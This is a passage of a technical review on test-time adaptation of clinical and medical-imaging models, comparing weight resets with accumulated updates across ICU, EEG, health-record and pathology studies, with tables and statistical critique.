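If three inputs had importance scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the software would hide them 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. Training begins with a warm-up that uses fixed hiding probabilities, after which the software recalculates them after each pass through the training data. Once the model is in use, the software recalculates them at every gradient step.

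The other new component is a set of four *prototypes*, points in the encoder's feature space that each represent a cluster of similar patients in the development data. The network learns them during training, with a penalty that keeps the clusters about equally large. When a new patient arrives, an extra loss pulls the patient's features $z$ towards the prototypes to keep noisy readings or a hospital's peculiarities from moving the encoder too far.

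Forcing one patient to resemble all four clusters would make no sense. The software therefore adds three noisy copies of the patient's features and looks for the cheapest way to match the four points to the four prototypes, a calculation known as optimal transport. The real features can go mostly to the clusters they resemble, while the copies cover the rest. The full loss in use is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{test}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ssl}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert z_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

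where $p_j$ now stands for prototype $j$, $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of point $i$ that goes to it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull.

For each hourly input, the software takes five gradient steps on this loss, changing only the encoder. It then computes the risk score and restores the source weights. Each step takes 0.29 seconds, so each score takes about 1.5 seconds. A hospital with 100 intensive-care patients would need roughly two and a half minutes of computing per hour on one machine.

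### Results with a reset after every input

The table shows the AUC in percent for the source model and seven ways of adapting it.

| Method | Site A | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 84.01 | 83.75 | 75.28 |
| Tent | 82.19 | 83.06 | 74.34 |
| SAR | 84.30 | 83.20 | 75.72 |
| CoTTA | 83.12 | 83.81 | 76.60 |
| Plain test-time training | 82.55 | 82.81 | 76.45 |
| AdaTTT, weighted masking only | 84.61 | 83.98 | 76.84 |
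| AdaTTT, prototype matching only | 84.54 | 83.84 | 76.79 |
| AdaTTT | 85.02 | 84.10 | 77.17 |

AdaTTT performed best in all three groups, improving on the source model by 1.0, 0.35 and 1.9 points. The source model's AUC was 8.7 points lower on MIMIC-IV than at Site A, and AdaTTT recovered about a fifth of that difference. Retraining with labels achieves far more. Lam and colleagues used it to raise Vent.io's AUC on MIMIC-IV from 0.73 to 0.873, and a quarter of the available training data was enough for acceptable performance.

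Lu and Nemati tested eight adaptation methods from other researchers. Seven lowered the AUC at Site A, seven at Site B and three on MIMIC-IV. Every gradient-based method was reset to the source weights after each input, so accumulated drift in the weights cannot explain these drops. Plain test-time training is the most informative case because it uses the same network and the same kind of reconstruction as AdaTTT. Its AUC fell 1.5 points at Site A, where there was probably little shift to correct, and rose 1.2 points on MIMIC-IV.

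The choice of what to hide made a large difference. When Lu and Nemati replaced AdaTTT's weighted masking with random masking, the AUC fell to 82.45, 82.60 and 74.21, below the source model in every group. The version with only prototype matching also lacks weighted masking but still beat the source model, probably because it skips the masking task during use. Most other settings had little effect. Changing the loss weights or the warm-up length moved the AUC by about 0.1 points or less. Lu and Nemati mention similar trends for kidney injury and death in hospital but give no figures.

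#### How certain the gains are

The study's standard errors for AdaTTT are only 0.05 to 0.08 points. They come from 20 runs on the same patients, so they reflect randomness in the method, such as which values the software hides, but not the much larger uncertainty from the choice of patients. The usual Hanley–McNeil formula, with each stay as one case, gives standard errors of about 2.4 points at Site A, 2.1 at Site B and 1.8 on MIMIC-IV.

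Part of that uncertainty cancels when the two models are compared, because both score the same patients. For the gain on MIMIC-IV to be significant at the 5% level, the sampling errors of the two AUCs would need a correlation of about 0.86, which is plausible for a model and a lightly adapted copy of it. The gain at Site A would require a correlation of 0.98, and the gain at Site B more than 0.99. So the gain on MIMIC-IV is probably real, but the one at Site B could easily be due to chance.

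The evidence on calibration is even weaker. Lu and Nemati report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient needed ventilation, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. AdaTTT lowered it from 0.089 to 0.086 at Site A, from 0.089 to 0.085 at Site B, and from 0.111 to 0.106 on MIMIC-IV. These improvements are much smaller than the reported standard errors, which range from 0.02 to 0.04.

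All of these Brier scores are also rather poor. A program that gave every patient the same risk, equal to the share of patients in the group who went on a ventilator, would score 0.053, 0.052 and 0.104, better than AdaTTT in every group. Lu and Nemati don't state whether they calculated the score per stay or per hour. Per hour, the outcome would probably be rarer, and the constant prediction would do even better. AdaTTT ranks patients much better than a constant prediction could, but a doctor should not read its risk estimates as probabilities.

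### What happened when updates carried over

To test carrying over, the software took one gradient step at each new data point and kept the update. Lu and Nemati tracked the *cumulative AUC*, which covers all patients seen so far. At Site B and on MIMIC-IV, it rose at first, reaching 80.27% on MIMIC-IV, then gradually declined as more patients were added. They write that the decline is "likely due to accumulated adaptation noise", which makes the model rely less on the features it originally learned.

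The 80.27% covers only the patients up to that point in the stream, so it is not directly comparable to the 77.17% with resets. A fair comparison would use the resetting version's cumulative AUC on those same patients.

The encoder probably carried over a very large number of updates. Elsewhere in the study, a data point is one hourly input. Lam and colleagues report a median stay of 52 hours for patients in San Diego who did not need a ventilator, and 141 hours for those in MIMIC-IV. If a data point means the same here and stays in the test groups were similar, the encoder took over 100,000 steps at Site B and more than 250,000 on MIMIC-IV. That is as long as a run on CCC, the image benchmark on which several methods collapsed. If a data point meant a whole stay, the encoder took only about 2,000 steps on MIMIC-IV, and drift would be a much less likely explanation.

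The two versions also differ in the number of steps, because the resetting version takes five per input and the carry-over version takes one. With resets, AdaTTT's AUC rose steadily as Lu and Nemati increased the number of steps from one to five. Taking only one step therefore puts the carry-over version at a disadvantage on the current input, although keeping the updates from five steps per input would move its weights away from the source model faster. The carry-over version should be compared with a resetting version that also takes one step.

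### Other ways for the curve to fall

Early values of a cumulative AUC are based on very few positive cases. Among the first 100 MIMIC-IV patients in the stream, about 12 would have needed a ventilator, which gives the AUC a standard error of about 8 points. After 500 patients it would still be 3.6 points. A model whose true AUC stayed at 77% could easily show 80% early on by chance. The curve would then fall slowly as more patients were added, much like the decline that Lu and Nemati describe. Reporting the peak of such a curve overstates the early gain.

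Two live tests of Vent.io in San Diego illustrate how unstable an AUC is when so few patients are ventilated. In the month-long test by Lam and colleagues, 16 of 276 patients went on a ventilator and the AUC was 0.908. *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction* (Lu and Nemati, 2026) reports a later test in which 14 of 247 patients were ventilated and the AUC was 0.752. The tests covered different periods and may have calculated the AUC differently, but sampling error alone could explain a gap that large.

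The cumulative AUC has another weakness that affects only the version that keeps its updates. It compares every ventilated patient with every non-ventilated patient so far, including pairs whose scores came from very different weights. If ventilated patients score 1.19 standard deviations higher than the rest on average, and the scores follow bell curves, the AUC is 80%. If the updates also slowly raise everyone's score, by two standard deviations over the whole stream, the cumulative AUC ends at about 77%. It falls even though the model ranks each day's patients as well as it did at the start, because many late patients who were not ventilated outscore early patients who were.

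A rise like that would still be a problem in a hospital, because a fixed alarm threshold would produce more and more false alarms. But the cause would be a change in the level of the scores, and the model might still rely on the same measurements. Rescaling the scores periodically could correct the change.

The order of the patients could matter too, because the curve would fall even for a frozen model if later patients happened to be harder to rank. Lu and Nemati don't state how they ordered the stream or whether they tried more than one order. They could not have used the true order on MIMIC-IV, because the database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount and gives the real period only as a three-year range, as *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders* explains. Lu and Nemati attribute the early rise to adaptation to "recent distributional shifts",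 but MIMIC-IV provides no reliable way to tell which patients were recent.

It is also unclear in what order the software processed the hourly inputs. In a working unit, each hour brings new data from all patients, so consecutive updates come from different people. A replay of old records might instead run each stay from beginning to end. The encoder would then take 50 or 100 steps in a row on one patient before moving to the next, far more than the five steps that the resetting version ever takes from the source weights. Damage from such runs would be weak evidence of what would happen in a hospital that updates its model on all current patients every hour.

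### Noise, or a steady pull?

Even if the weights did drift and the model did get worse, Lu and Nemati's explanation combines two claims, that noise built up and that the model came to rely on different features. They describe no measurements of feature importance under carry-over. Their importance scores come from training and from one example of test-time training, in which respiratory rate gained importance from step to step while some other inputs stayed stable. They consider this clinically plausible, but a single case cannot show how the weights would change over thousands of patients.

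The updates may also push the encoder in a consistent direction rather than just adding noise, because AdaTTT's masking rule replaces the most important input with another patient's value at every step. An encoder that ignores this misleading value can rebuild the rest of the record more accurately. In training, the labelled loss discourages the encoder from ignoring the input, because the input helps to predict ventilation, but nothing discourages this once the model is in use.

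If carried-over updates did make the encoder ignore its most important input, that input would lose importance, and the software would hide it less often and another input more often. The process might correct itself, or it might gradually even out the importance of all the leading measurements. This is only a hypothesis, and the respiratory rate example suggests the opposite. It would be easy to check because the software already calculates the importance scores at every step.

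The fixed prototypes should limit large movements by keeping the encoder's features near those of the development patients, but they would not necessarily prevent a change in which of the measurements matter. A loss computed only from the features could miss such a change, as could PeTTA's distance measure.

The study also cannot show whether other methods tolerate carry-over better on patient data. Lu and Nemati reset even CoTTA after every input, so its safeguards for keeping updates had almost no effect. CoTTA's AUC of 76.60 on MIMIC-IV therefore measures how well it adapts to one input at a time. Tent, SAR and T3A (which adjusts only the classifier) did carry over some information, because they used a buffer of recent inputs.

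### What a decisive comparison would need

The number of steps and the reset policy have to vary separately. One step and five steps would each be tested with a reset after every input, with resets at longer intervals, and with no resets. Several intervals are worth testing, since delaying resets did considerable harm in the image tests by Lim and colleagues.

A reset between patients would be a useful addition. Updates would then carry over from a patient's earlier hours to their later ones, but never to another patient. If this version did well and full carry-over declined, the problem would be transfer between patients. In a live unit, the software would have to store a separate encoder for each current patient, but this would take little storage because the three layers of Vent.io have only about 42,000 weights.

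Each policy should run on several random orders of the same patients, with the hourly inputs interleaved as they would be in a hospital. Site B has the real dates, so its runs should also include the true order.

The most important change would be to set aside a fixed panel of patients who never contribute an update. At regular intervals, the researchers would save the weights and use them to score the whole panel. Any change in the panel's AUC or calibration would then come from the weights, because the patients stay the same and each AUC is calculated from a single version of the model. Seto and colleagues did something similar with noisy photographs.

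The panel would also make feature importance comparable over time. Importance depends on both the patients' values and the model's weights, so it can change when new patients arrive even if the model stays the same. When Lam and colleagues moved from the San Diego data to MIMIC-IV, blood pH and oxygen pressure replaced lymphocytes and albumin among the top inputs.

Researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole stays, because one patient's hourly scores are far from independent. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) does this with 20,000 resamples to compare AI systems on questions about intensive-care records. In a stream with carry-over, resampling the stays would also change the updates, so every resample would need a new run. A fixed panel avoids this because the saved weights stay the same when researchers resample the patients.

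MIMIC-IV has enough data for such a test. With 10,000 stays in the panel, the standard error of an AUC near 77% would fall to about 0.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between two saved versions would be smaller still. About 25,000 stays would remain for the updates. At 0.29 seconds per hourly step, one pass through them would take around 12 days, though passes in different orders could run at the same time.

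If the panel's AUC held steady while the cumulative AUC fell, the decline would come from the patients or from changes in the level of the scores. If the panel's AUC also fell, comparing the importance scores across the different patient orders would distinguish a consistent drift from the noise that Lu and Nemati suspect.

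## Other tests on patient data

Medical programs differ in what they treat as one case. For AdaTTT, the intensive-care method, a case is one hour of a patient's stay. A program that reads brain waves may treat ten seconds of recording as a case, and one that outlines organs may work on a single slice of a scan. In all three, the software could reset its weights between patients instead of after every case or never. In their survey, Niu and colleagues similarly distinguish improvement for the current instance, over an episode, and over a whole stream of use.

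The best option depends on where the shift comes from. Suppose the readings in each window of a recording are off by the sum of three amounts: an equipment offset that is the same for everyone, a personal offset with variance $\tau^2$ across patients, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ that changes from window to window. The right correction removes the first two.

| Source of the correction | Average squared error |
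|---|---|
| The current window only | $\sigma^2$ |
| All $m$ windows of this patient so far | $\sigma^2/m$ |
| Many earlier patients | $\tau^2$ |
| The previous patient only | $2\tau^2$ |

Carrying updates across patients beats a reset after every window if patients differ less than windows do, for instance because a new scanner changes every image in the same way. But once a patient has supplied more than $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ windows, that patient's own data give a better correction. The last row is the danger in mixing people. A model that adapts fast enough to follow one person starts the next with twice the error of a general average. (The calculation treats the shift as a simple offset and leaves out any steady pull from the self-supervised task.)

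### Brain and heart recordings with a fresh start

Chen, Gui and Luo (2026), in *MedTS-TTT*, adapt a network to short stretches of electrical recordings from the brain (EEG) and the heart (ECG). They used two public EEG collections on dementia and two ECG collections on heart disease. No person appeared in both the training and the test data.

Each layer of their network contains a small matrix $W$ of "fast" weights. The layer converts the recording into three sets of features, called keys $K$, values $V$ and queries $Q$, and takes one gradient step on

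$$\tfrac12\,\lVert \mathrm{LN}(KW)-(V-K)\rVert^2$$

where LN rescales the features to a standard mean and variance. It then applies the updated $W$ to $Q$. The network takes the same step during ordinary training, while the labels train the rest of the weights around it. Training can therefore favour features for which the step helps the main task, an advantage over methods that add the update only after training.

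The method averaged 75.2% accuracy over the four collections, 0.9 points above the best of nine other networks. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points without the fast-weight module and by 3.6 points with a standard test-time training module in its place, so the standard module added only about 1.4 points. But removing the module also removes a trained part of the network. To measure the effect of the update alone, the researchers would have had to keep the module and skip the update. They describe the update as applying to each sample separately, with nothing carried over to the next, and leave longer streams to future work.

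*NeuroTTT* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the Y-shaped design, with self-supervised tasks that suit EEG. In one task, the software removes a band of frequencies and the network identifies which band is missing. In another, the software swaps the signals from the front and back of the head, and the network detects the swap. For each test sample, the software takes one small gradient step on all the weights. The method can then keep the update or reset the weights, but the published settings turn online updating off, so the results come from resetting.

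The researchers also tested Tent, which they describe as needing no reset. They used two networks on three tasks: recognising imagined words, detecting mental stress and recognising imagined movements. Tent did better than the self-supervised version in five of the six comparisons, but usually by a small margin. This is weak evidence for keeping updates, because the two versions also differ in their losses, batch sizes and the weights they change. The stress task also covered only four people and the movement task only two. With so few people, even a model that never resets is adapting to the same person most of the time.

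Test-time training improved results modestly on imagined words, where the training data included the same people, and more on the two tasks with new people. This suggests that the updates corrected for differences between individuals.

### Brain recordings without a reset

Kept updates did much worse in a larger EEG benchmark. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested four pretrained networks on five collections, again with separate people for training and testing. Tent kept its updates through each test set. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, so a model that always predicts the same class scores 50% with two classes and 20% with five.

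For CBraMod, one of the networks that Wang, Deng and colleagues had used successfully with Tent, the reported losses imply these scores:

| Task | Source model | Tent | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal recording | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Five sleep stages | 51% | 20% | 20% |
| Six kinds of EEG event | 38% | 17% | 17% |

CBraMod had evidently collapsed on all three. Tent also reduced balanced accuracy on these tasks for every other network, though usually by less. Lee and colleagues froze the pretrained encoder and trained only a small classifier, whereas Wang, Deng and colleagues trained the whole network, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither study tested Tent with a reset. Lee and colleagues also did not measure drift, so the damage could have come from the first few updates rather than from thousands of small ones.

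The order of the recordings could matter a great deal. A batch of 64 ten-second windows covers less than 11 minutes, so if the windows arrive in order, a whole batch may come from one person with one diagnosis. Entropy minimisation would then reinforce the model's first guess about that person and bias its predictions for the next person.

T3A, the most stable method in the benchmark, changes no network weights. It stores the features of confidently classified windows and uses their averages as a new classifier, which carries over from one patient to the next. On seizure detection, it raised one network's balanced accuracy by 18.9 points but its AUC by only 1.1. T3A had mostly changed how readily the network classified a window as a seizure, so a hospital might get much of the same benefit by choosing a different alarm threshold. On sleep stages, T3A reduced the chance-corrected agreement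 with the true labels for all four networks.

*StableSleep* (Arasu and Jahangiri, 2025) adds two safeguards to Tent for classifying sleep stages. The software pauses updates when the entropy is unusually high or low, and a drift alarm resets the model to a running average of its adapted settings. Because the reset doesn't restore the source model, a slow shift could remain afterward. Arasu and Jahangiri report that adaptation beat the frozen model and that the reset limited drift, but they give no scores for the frozen model or for adaptation without the reset.

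### Health records

*TAMER* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) predicts death in hospital and readmission within 30 days from four collections of health records, with 4,000 to 73,386 samples each. The method extends an existing network with a small layer that learns to reconstruct the network's features and a group of "expert" subnetworks, which a router weights differently for each patient. During use, the software updates only the reconstruction layer and keeps the updated weights as new patients arrive.

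The TAMER paper mainly reports AUPRC, which summarises what share of flagged patients really have the outcome as the model flags more patients. Ranking patients at random gives an AUPRC about equal to the share who have the outcome, which is 9.6% for deaths in MIMIC-IV. TAMER raised a standard recurrent network's AUPRC for predicting these deaths from 50.7% to 56.3%. Most of the improvement may come from the experts, because the network reached 55.9% when only the experts were added.

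In a second experiment, what should be the same model, with experts and no updates, scored 52.7%. Compared with that score, the updates would add 3.7 points instead of 0.4. The two baseline scores differ by far more than 0.4 points, so the value of the updates is very uncertain.

The test also provides little evidence about how updates accumulate. The software processes 1,024 patients at a time, and the test set is a fifth of each collection. If it updates once per batch, it makes about 12 updates on MIMIC-IV and 15 on the largest collection. The smallest test set has 800 patients and fits into a single batch, so no update carries over to a later one. The best step size was also only 0.00001. With steps of 0.01, the AUPRC on MIMIC-IV fell to 51.0%, below that of the model without updates, though sampling error could explain the difference.

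Such large batches also make each patient's prediction depend on an update from more than a thousand patients, even if the weights are reset after every batch. No intensive-care unit admits that many at once.

Zhu and colleagues also trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV, and vice versa. TAMER raised the AUPRC in 17 of 18 comparisons. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital and their years overlap, although Zhu and colleagues present this as a change of hospital system. The comparisons add the experts and the updates together, so they don't measure how much each contributed.

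### Scans from several hospitals

Carry-over is more promising for medical images, because a camera or scanner affects every image it produces. Most of these studies measure the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. A perfect outline scores 100%.

*Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents VPTTA, a method that adapts each image and leaves the network frozen. VPTTA learns a *prompt* for each image, a small grid of 27 or 75 numbers that rescales the image's broad patterns of brightness and colour. It adjusts the prompt with one gradient step to bring the network's internal statistics closer to those from training. It stores the 40 most recent prompts and starts each new one from a weighted average of the 16 whose images were most similar to the new image.

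The researchers tested VPTTA on retinal photographs from five centres and on images of bowel polyps from four, training on one centre and testing on the others. The average Dice score rose from 65.9% to 71.9% on the retinal images and from 75.8% to 80.5% on the polyps.

On the retinal images, the basic version of the method scored 70.2% with stored prompts and 66.9% without them, when each image started afresh. Carrying information over contributed more than adapting to each image alone. The learned prompts looked similar even for images from different centres, which explains why an earlier prompt was a good starting point.

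Retaining changes to the network itself was riskier. The table shows each method's average Dice score on each of three passes through the retinal images.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 65.86 | 65.86 | 65.86 |
| Tent | 68.13 | 61.86 | 59.02 |
| CoTTA | 68.98 | 67.32 | 66.32 |
| SAR | 70.03 | 69.00 | 68.58 |
| VPTTA | 71.93 | 71.55 | 71.07 |

Tent helped at first and then did increasing harm. Each round had between 1,310 and 2,009 updates, one per image, depending on the training centre, so Tent fell below the source model within about 4,000 updates, far fewer than a run of the CCC image benchmark contains. VPTTA declined only slightly, but *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) argues that VPTTA's stored prompts also accumulate errors, which compound over time. The software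 stores each prompt for 40 images, but a mistake can last longer because new prompts start from earlier ones.

On the polyp images, Tent scored 58.4%, compared with 75.8% for the source model without updates. Chen, Pan and colleagues suggest that, because polyps are hard to see, the networks came to predict with high confidence that there was almost nothing to outline. DomainAdaptor, which resets before each adaptation, scored 74.3%, still below the source model. It also differs from Tent in other ways, so the reset may not account for the whole difference between their scores.

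### When the scanner changes

Huang (*When Online Adaptation Hurts*, 2026) trained a network to outline parts of the heart on scans from Siemens machines, then tested it on scans from three other manufacturers' machines, one manufacturer after another. None of the methods reset the weights between manufacturers. The scores are Dice percentages.

| Method | Philips, first | GE, second | Canon, third |
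|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| New batch statistics only | 67.6 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Tent | 73.2 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| CoTTA | 78.8 | 71.6 | 64.0 |
| Frozen model, 28 views per image | 80.3 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

Huang emphasises that all the updating methods did worse than the source model on average, but their results over time differ. Tent started well below the source model and ended 3.3 points above it. Its lead over using new batch statistics alone, which roughly measures what its kept updates added, grew from 5.6 to 9.3 points. CoTTA declined relative to the source model and ended almost 9 points below it.

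The manufacturers appear in only one order, so the effect of accumulated updates cannot be separated from the effect of the scanner. Tent may simply work well on Canon scans. Huang calls the paper a research draft and reports neither the number of patients nor any repeated runs, so the figures are weak evidence for either policy.

The method with the best average score kept the weights frozen and averaged the network's predictions over 28 resized and flipped versions of each image. This improved the overall score from 76.8% to 77.9%. A hospital could use this method without any risk of drift, though it requires 28 predictions per image.

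On prostate scans, carrying updates over between groups looked better than resetting. *A3-TTA* (2026) adapted a network to three groups of scans in sequence and reported Dice scores of 85.1%, 81.1% and 84.6%, an average of 83.6%. The average was 81.1% when the method adapted to a single group. If both averages cover the same groups and the same number of passes, not resetting between groups raised the average by 2.5 points. Updates apparently carried over within each group in both versions, so the result doesn't show what a reset after every patient would do. In a second pass through the three groups, Tent's scores declined while those of CoTTA and SAR remained fairly stable.

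### Few direct comparisons

None of these studies compares resetting the weights after each patient with letting updates accumulate, using the same method and the same stream of patients. VPTTA comes closest because it was tested with and without stored prompts, but it never changes the network's weights. Its success supports carrying over a small correction to the image, which is a much smaller change than letting thousands of updates accumulate in an encoder.

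Larger benchmarks have not yet filled the gap. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 methods on seven kinds of medical image. It groups the methods by whether they transform the input, align features, regularise the output or estimate a prior. Methods in different groups differ in much more than their reset policy, so comparing the groups does not isolate the effect of resetting.

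These experiments also did not test resetting the weights between patients while letting updates accumulate within each recording, although this would suit much of the data. For example, a night of sleep contains about 960 windows of 30 seconds from one person. In *Test-Time Calibration*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary adaptation often fails to personalise a model when age, lifestyle and other illnesses make people's signals so different. They propose continuous self-supervised adaptation as part of the solution.

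*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) applies the same boundary to scans. A doctor's correction on one slice can improve the results on later slices of the same scan, but "nothing written here survives the episode". The paper proposes a separate store for experience from many cases, with its own rules and objectives.

In *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, Li, Zhan and colleagues try to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure during surgery. These drops are so rare that training on one patient's data is often unreliable, so the researchers supplement it with other samples. Resetting the weights between patients would discard information from other people that could help with rare events.

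Accumulating updates within one patient carries another risk, even if the weights are reset between patients. If someone's breathing rate rises slowly over two days because the lungs are failing, the encoder could adapt to the rise as though it were that person's normal state, since a self-supervised loss would not distinguish the illness from a personal difference. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the adapted model raises the alarm later than the source model on patients who deteriorate slowly.

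## Measurements of which features an adapted model relies on

Two models can give a patient the same risk score using different features, so a stable AUC doesn't show that an adapted model still relies on the same ones. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) proposed checking this more directly by explaining the old and updated models' predictions on the same input and measuring how far the two explanations differ. The input has to stay the same because feature importance can also change when new patients arrive.

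Artelt and colleagues measure the difference between explanations either as a distance or as the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine ignores overall size and responds only to changes in proportion. In the two-measurement example, the cosine between the source weights and the fully shifted ones is 0.96 even though the order of importance has reversed, so it helps to compare ranks as well.

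For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which scores each pixel or region by its influence on the prediction. One common method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

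Like Lu and Nemati's importance formula, this method multiplies a value by a slope, but it averages the slope over the whole path. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses the features in a late layer and produces a coarser map.

### A benchmark on tissue images

Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, made this comparison on a large scale. They used two collections of stained tissue images, Camelyon17, which has patches of lymph node with or without tumour from five hospitals, and NCT-CRC-HE, which has nine types of colorectal tissue. They tested 17 methods, including a control without adaptation, on five networks. Two are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, two are transformers, and the fifth, Phikon-v2, is a large network pretrained on pathology images.

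In each run, a method adapted the source model to a stream of 15,000 patches from one hospital or about 7,000 images from the second collection. The researchers then used both the source model and the adapted one to draw saliency maps for a fixed random set of images. Repeats with different random seeds brought the total to 2,958 runs.

Their Explanation Stability Index is the plain average of six measures of agreement between the two maps:

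| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Local visual patterns |
| Cosine similarity | Proportions of the pixel scores |
| Rank correlation $\rho$, rescaled to $(\rho+1)/2$ | Order of the pixels by score |
| Overlap of the top 20% | The most important regions |
| 1 minus KL divergence | The maps as probability distributions |
| 1 minus Wasserstein distance | How far importance would have to move across the image to turn one map into the other |

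The researchers capped and rescaled the last two measures so that all of them lie between 0 and 1. An index of 1 means the map did not change. They also ranked the methods within each of 174 matched groups of runs, with rank 1 for the most stable. The table shows some of the methods.

| Method | Mean rank | Stability index | Change in AUC | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.9 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
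| LAME | 2.3 | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| T3A | 3.0 | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |
| SAR | 9.5 | 0.934 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| New batch statistics only | 9.7 | 0.786 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Tent | 11.8 | 0.849 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| RoTTA | 15.2 | 0.903 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| CoTTA | 15.5 | 0.900 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

CoTTA and RoTTA, which are designed to keep adapting over long streams, had the worst mean ranks. Their importance maps changed while AUC and calibration stayed almost the same, so a hospital that monitored only AUC and calibration would have missed the change. The most important regions also overlapped less, which means that importance moved to other parts of the image rather than only becoming stronger or weaker. Adaptation brought negligible benefit, since no method in the benchmark raised the average AUC by more than 0.001.

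The methods that leave the main network frozen scored 1.000, but that score can be misleading. T3A's AUC fell by 0.134 while its maps stayed the same. T3A replaces the final classifier, so an index of exactly 1.000 probably means that the software explained the original network's output instead of T3A's predictions. LAME, which adjusts predictions so that similar images get similar labels, also leaves the maps unchanged. Bahumanya and colleagues counted 54 runs in which the AUC changed by less than 0.02 but calibration error rose by more than 0.05, and 51 of those runs used LAME or T3A.

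The convolutional networks changed most, with an average index of 0.806 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.898 for ResNet-50, compared with at least 0.997 for the other three networks. In the transformers and Phikon-v2, the researchers let only the last normalisation layers and the classifier change, so the updates could alter the features far less. The results therefore don't show that transformers are inherently resistant to drift.

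### Does accumulation explain the ranking?

Bahumanya and colleagues suggest that CoTTA and RoTTA disrupt explanations because their updates accumulate and gradually move the model away from the source. This is plausible, but they did not test any method both with and without resets.

Recomputing the batch-normalisation mean and variance gave the lowest average index, even though it changes no learned weights and so has no weight updates to accumulate. On EfficientNet-B3 it lowered the index to 0.479, compared with 0.776 for CoTTA. A model can evidently change what it relies on within a single batch, and restoring the weights afterwards would not prevent this. The method's mean rank is moderate only because the transformers have no batch normalisation for it to change.

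The ranks also exaggerate some differences. About half of the 174 groups involve transformers or Phikon-v2, where most methods scored 0.997 or higher. CoTTA ranked last on one transformer with a score of 0.980, which is a tiny change. The gap was larger on ResNet-50, where CoTTA scored 0.839, RoTTA scored 0.845, and most other methods that update weights scored about 0.89 or 0.90.

Those other methods usually keep their updates too, so accumulation alone can't distinguish them from CoTTA. The number of weights that change may also distinguish them. Han, Na and Hwang (2025) counted 86.4 million adapted weights for CoTTA and 0.04 million for Tent on a vision transformer in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*.

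The longer stream did not produce more movement. CoTTA's index was 0.907 on Camelyon17 and 0.868 on the shorter NCT-CRC-HE stream. The comparison is rough because NCT-CRC-HE has nine classes and a different shift, but it shows that the number of images was not the main influence on movement.

An experiment with Tent comes closest to testing accumulation. As the number of steps per batch rose from one to two, four and eight, the index fell from 0.890 to 0.883, 0.875 and 0.864. More updates moved the maps further, but one step per batch had already lowered the index by 0.110, and seven more steps lowered it by only another 0.026. The maps may have been approaching a limit, as the weights do in the two-measurement example, or the index may respond less to further changes once the maps differ. Eight steps on one batch also differ from one step on each of eight batches, which would bring in new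 patients.

A proper test would compute the index every few hundred updates, for the same method with and without resets. The published maps come from the end of each stream, so they don't show whether the change was an early jump or a slow drift. The streams also consist of patches, many of which can come from the same patient.

### Evidence from behaviour

Researchers can also infer what a model relies on from the cases it gets wrong. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird during training. A model that relies on the background fails on birds in unusual places. Tent barely changed average accuracy, which was 83.2% for the source model and 83.0% after adaptation. But in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 54.1%. The adapted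 model apparently relied more on the background than the source model did.

Updates probably did not need to accumulate for the worst group's accuracy to fall. MEMO, which adapts to altered copies of one image and normally resets the weights afterwards, reduced that accuracy further, to 50.5%.

The same work introduced a measure of reliance that needs no labels. The software cuts an image into patches, shuffles them, and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. A large fall means the prediction depended on the object's shape, which the shuffling destroys. When the method updated the model only on images with a confident prediction and a large fall, accuracy rose to 87.4% on average and 73.9% in the worst group. The choice of images therefore determined whether adaptation made the model rely more or less on the background.

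Some studies have also published saliency maps from several points in a stream. Han and colleagues' maps show Tent gradually focusing on small local regions, which they link to its collapse into predicting one class. *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows CoTTA's attention spreading out and settling on simple background features. By contrast, *Continual-MAE* (2023) shows that the source model's attention is scattered and that its method, which reconstructs hidden parts of the image, concentrates attention on the object. All three papers promote a new method and show only selected images, so the maps are weak evidence. Still, *Continual-MAE* suggests that updates from a reconstruction task can improve what a model attends to.

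### How far to trust the maps

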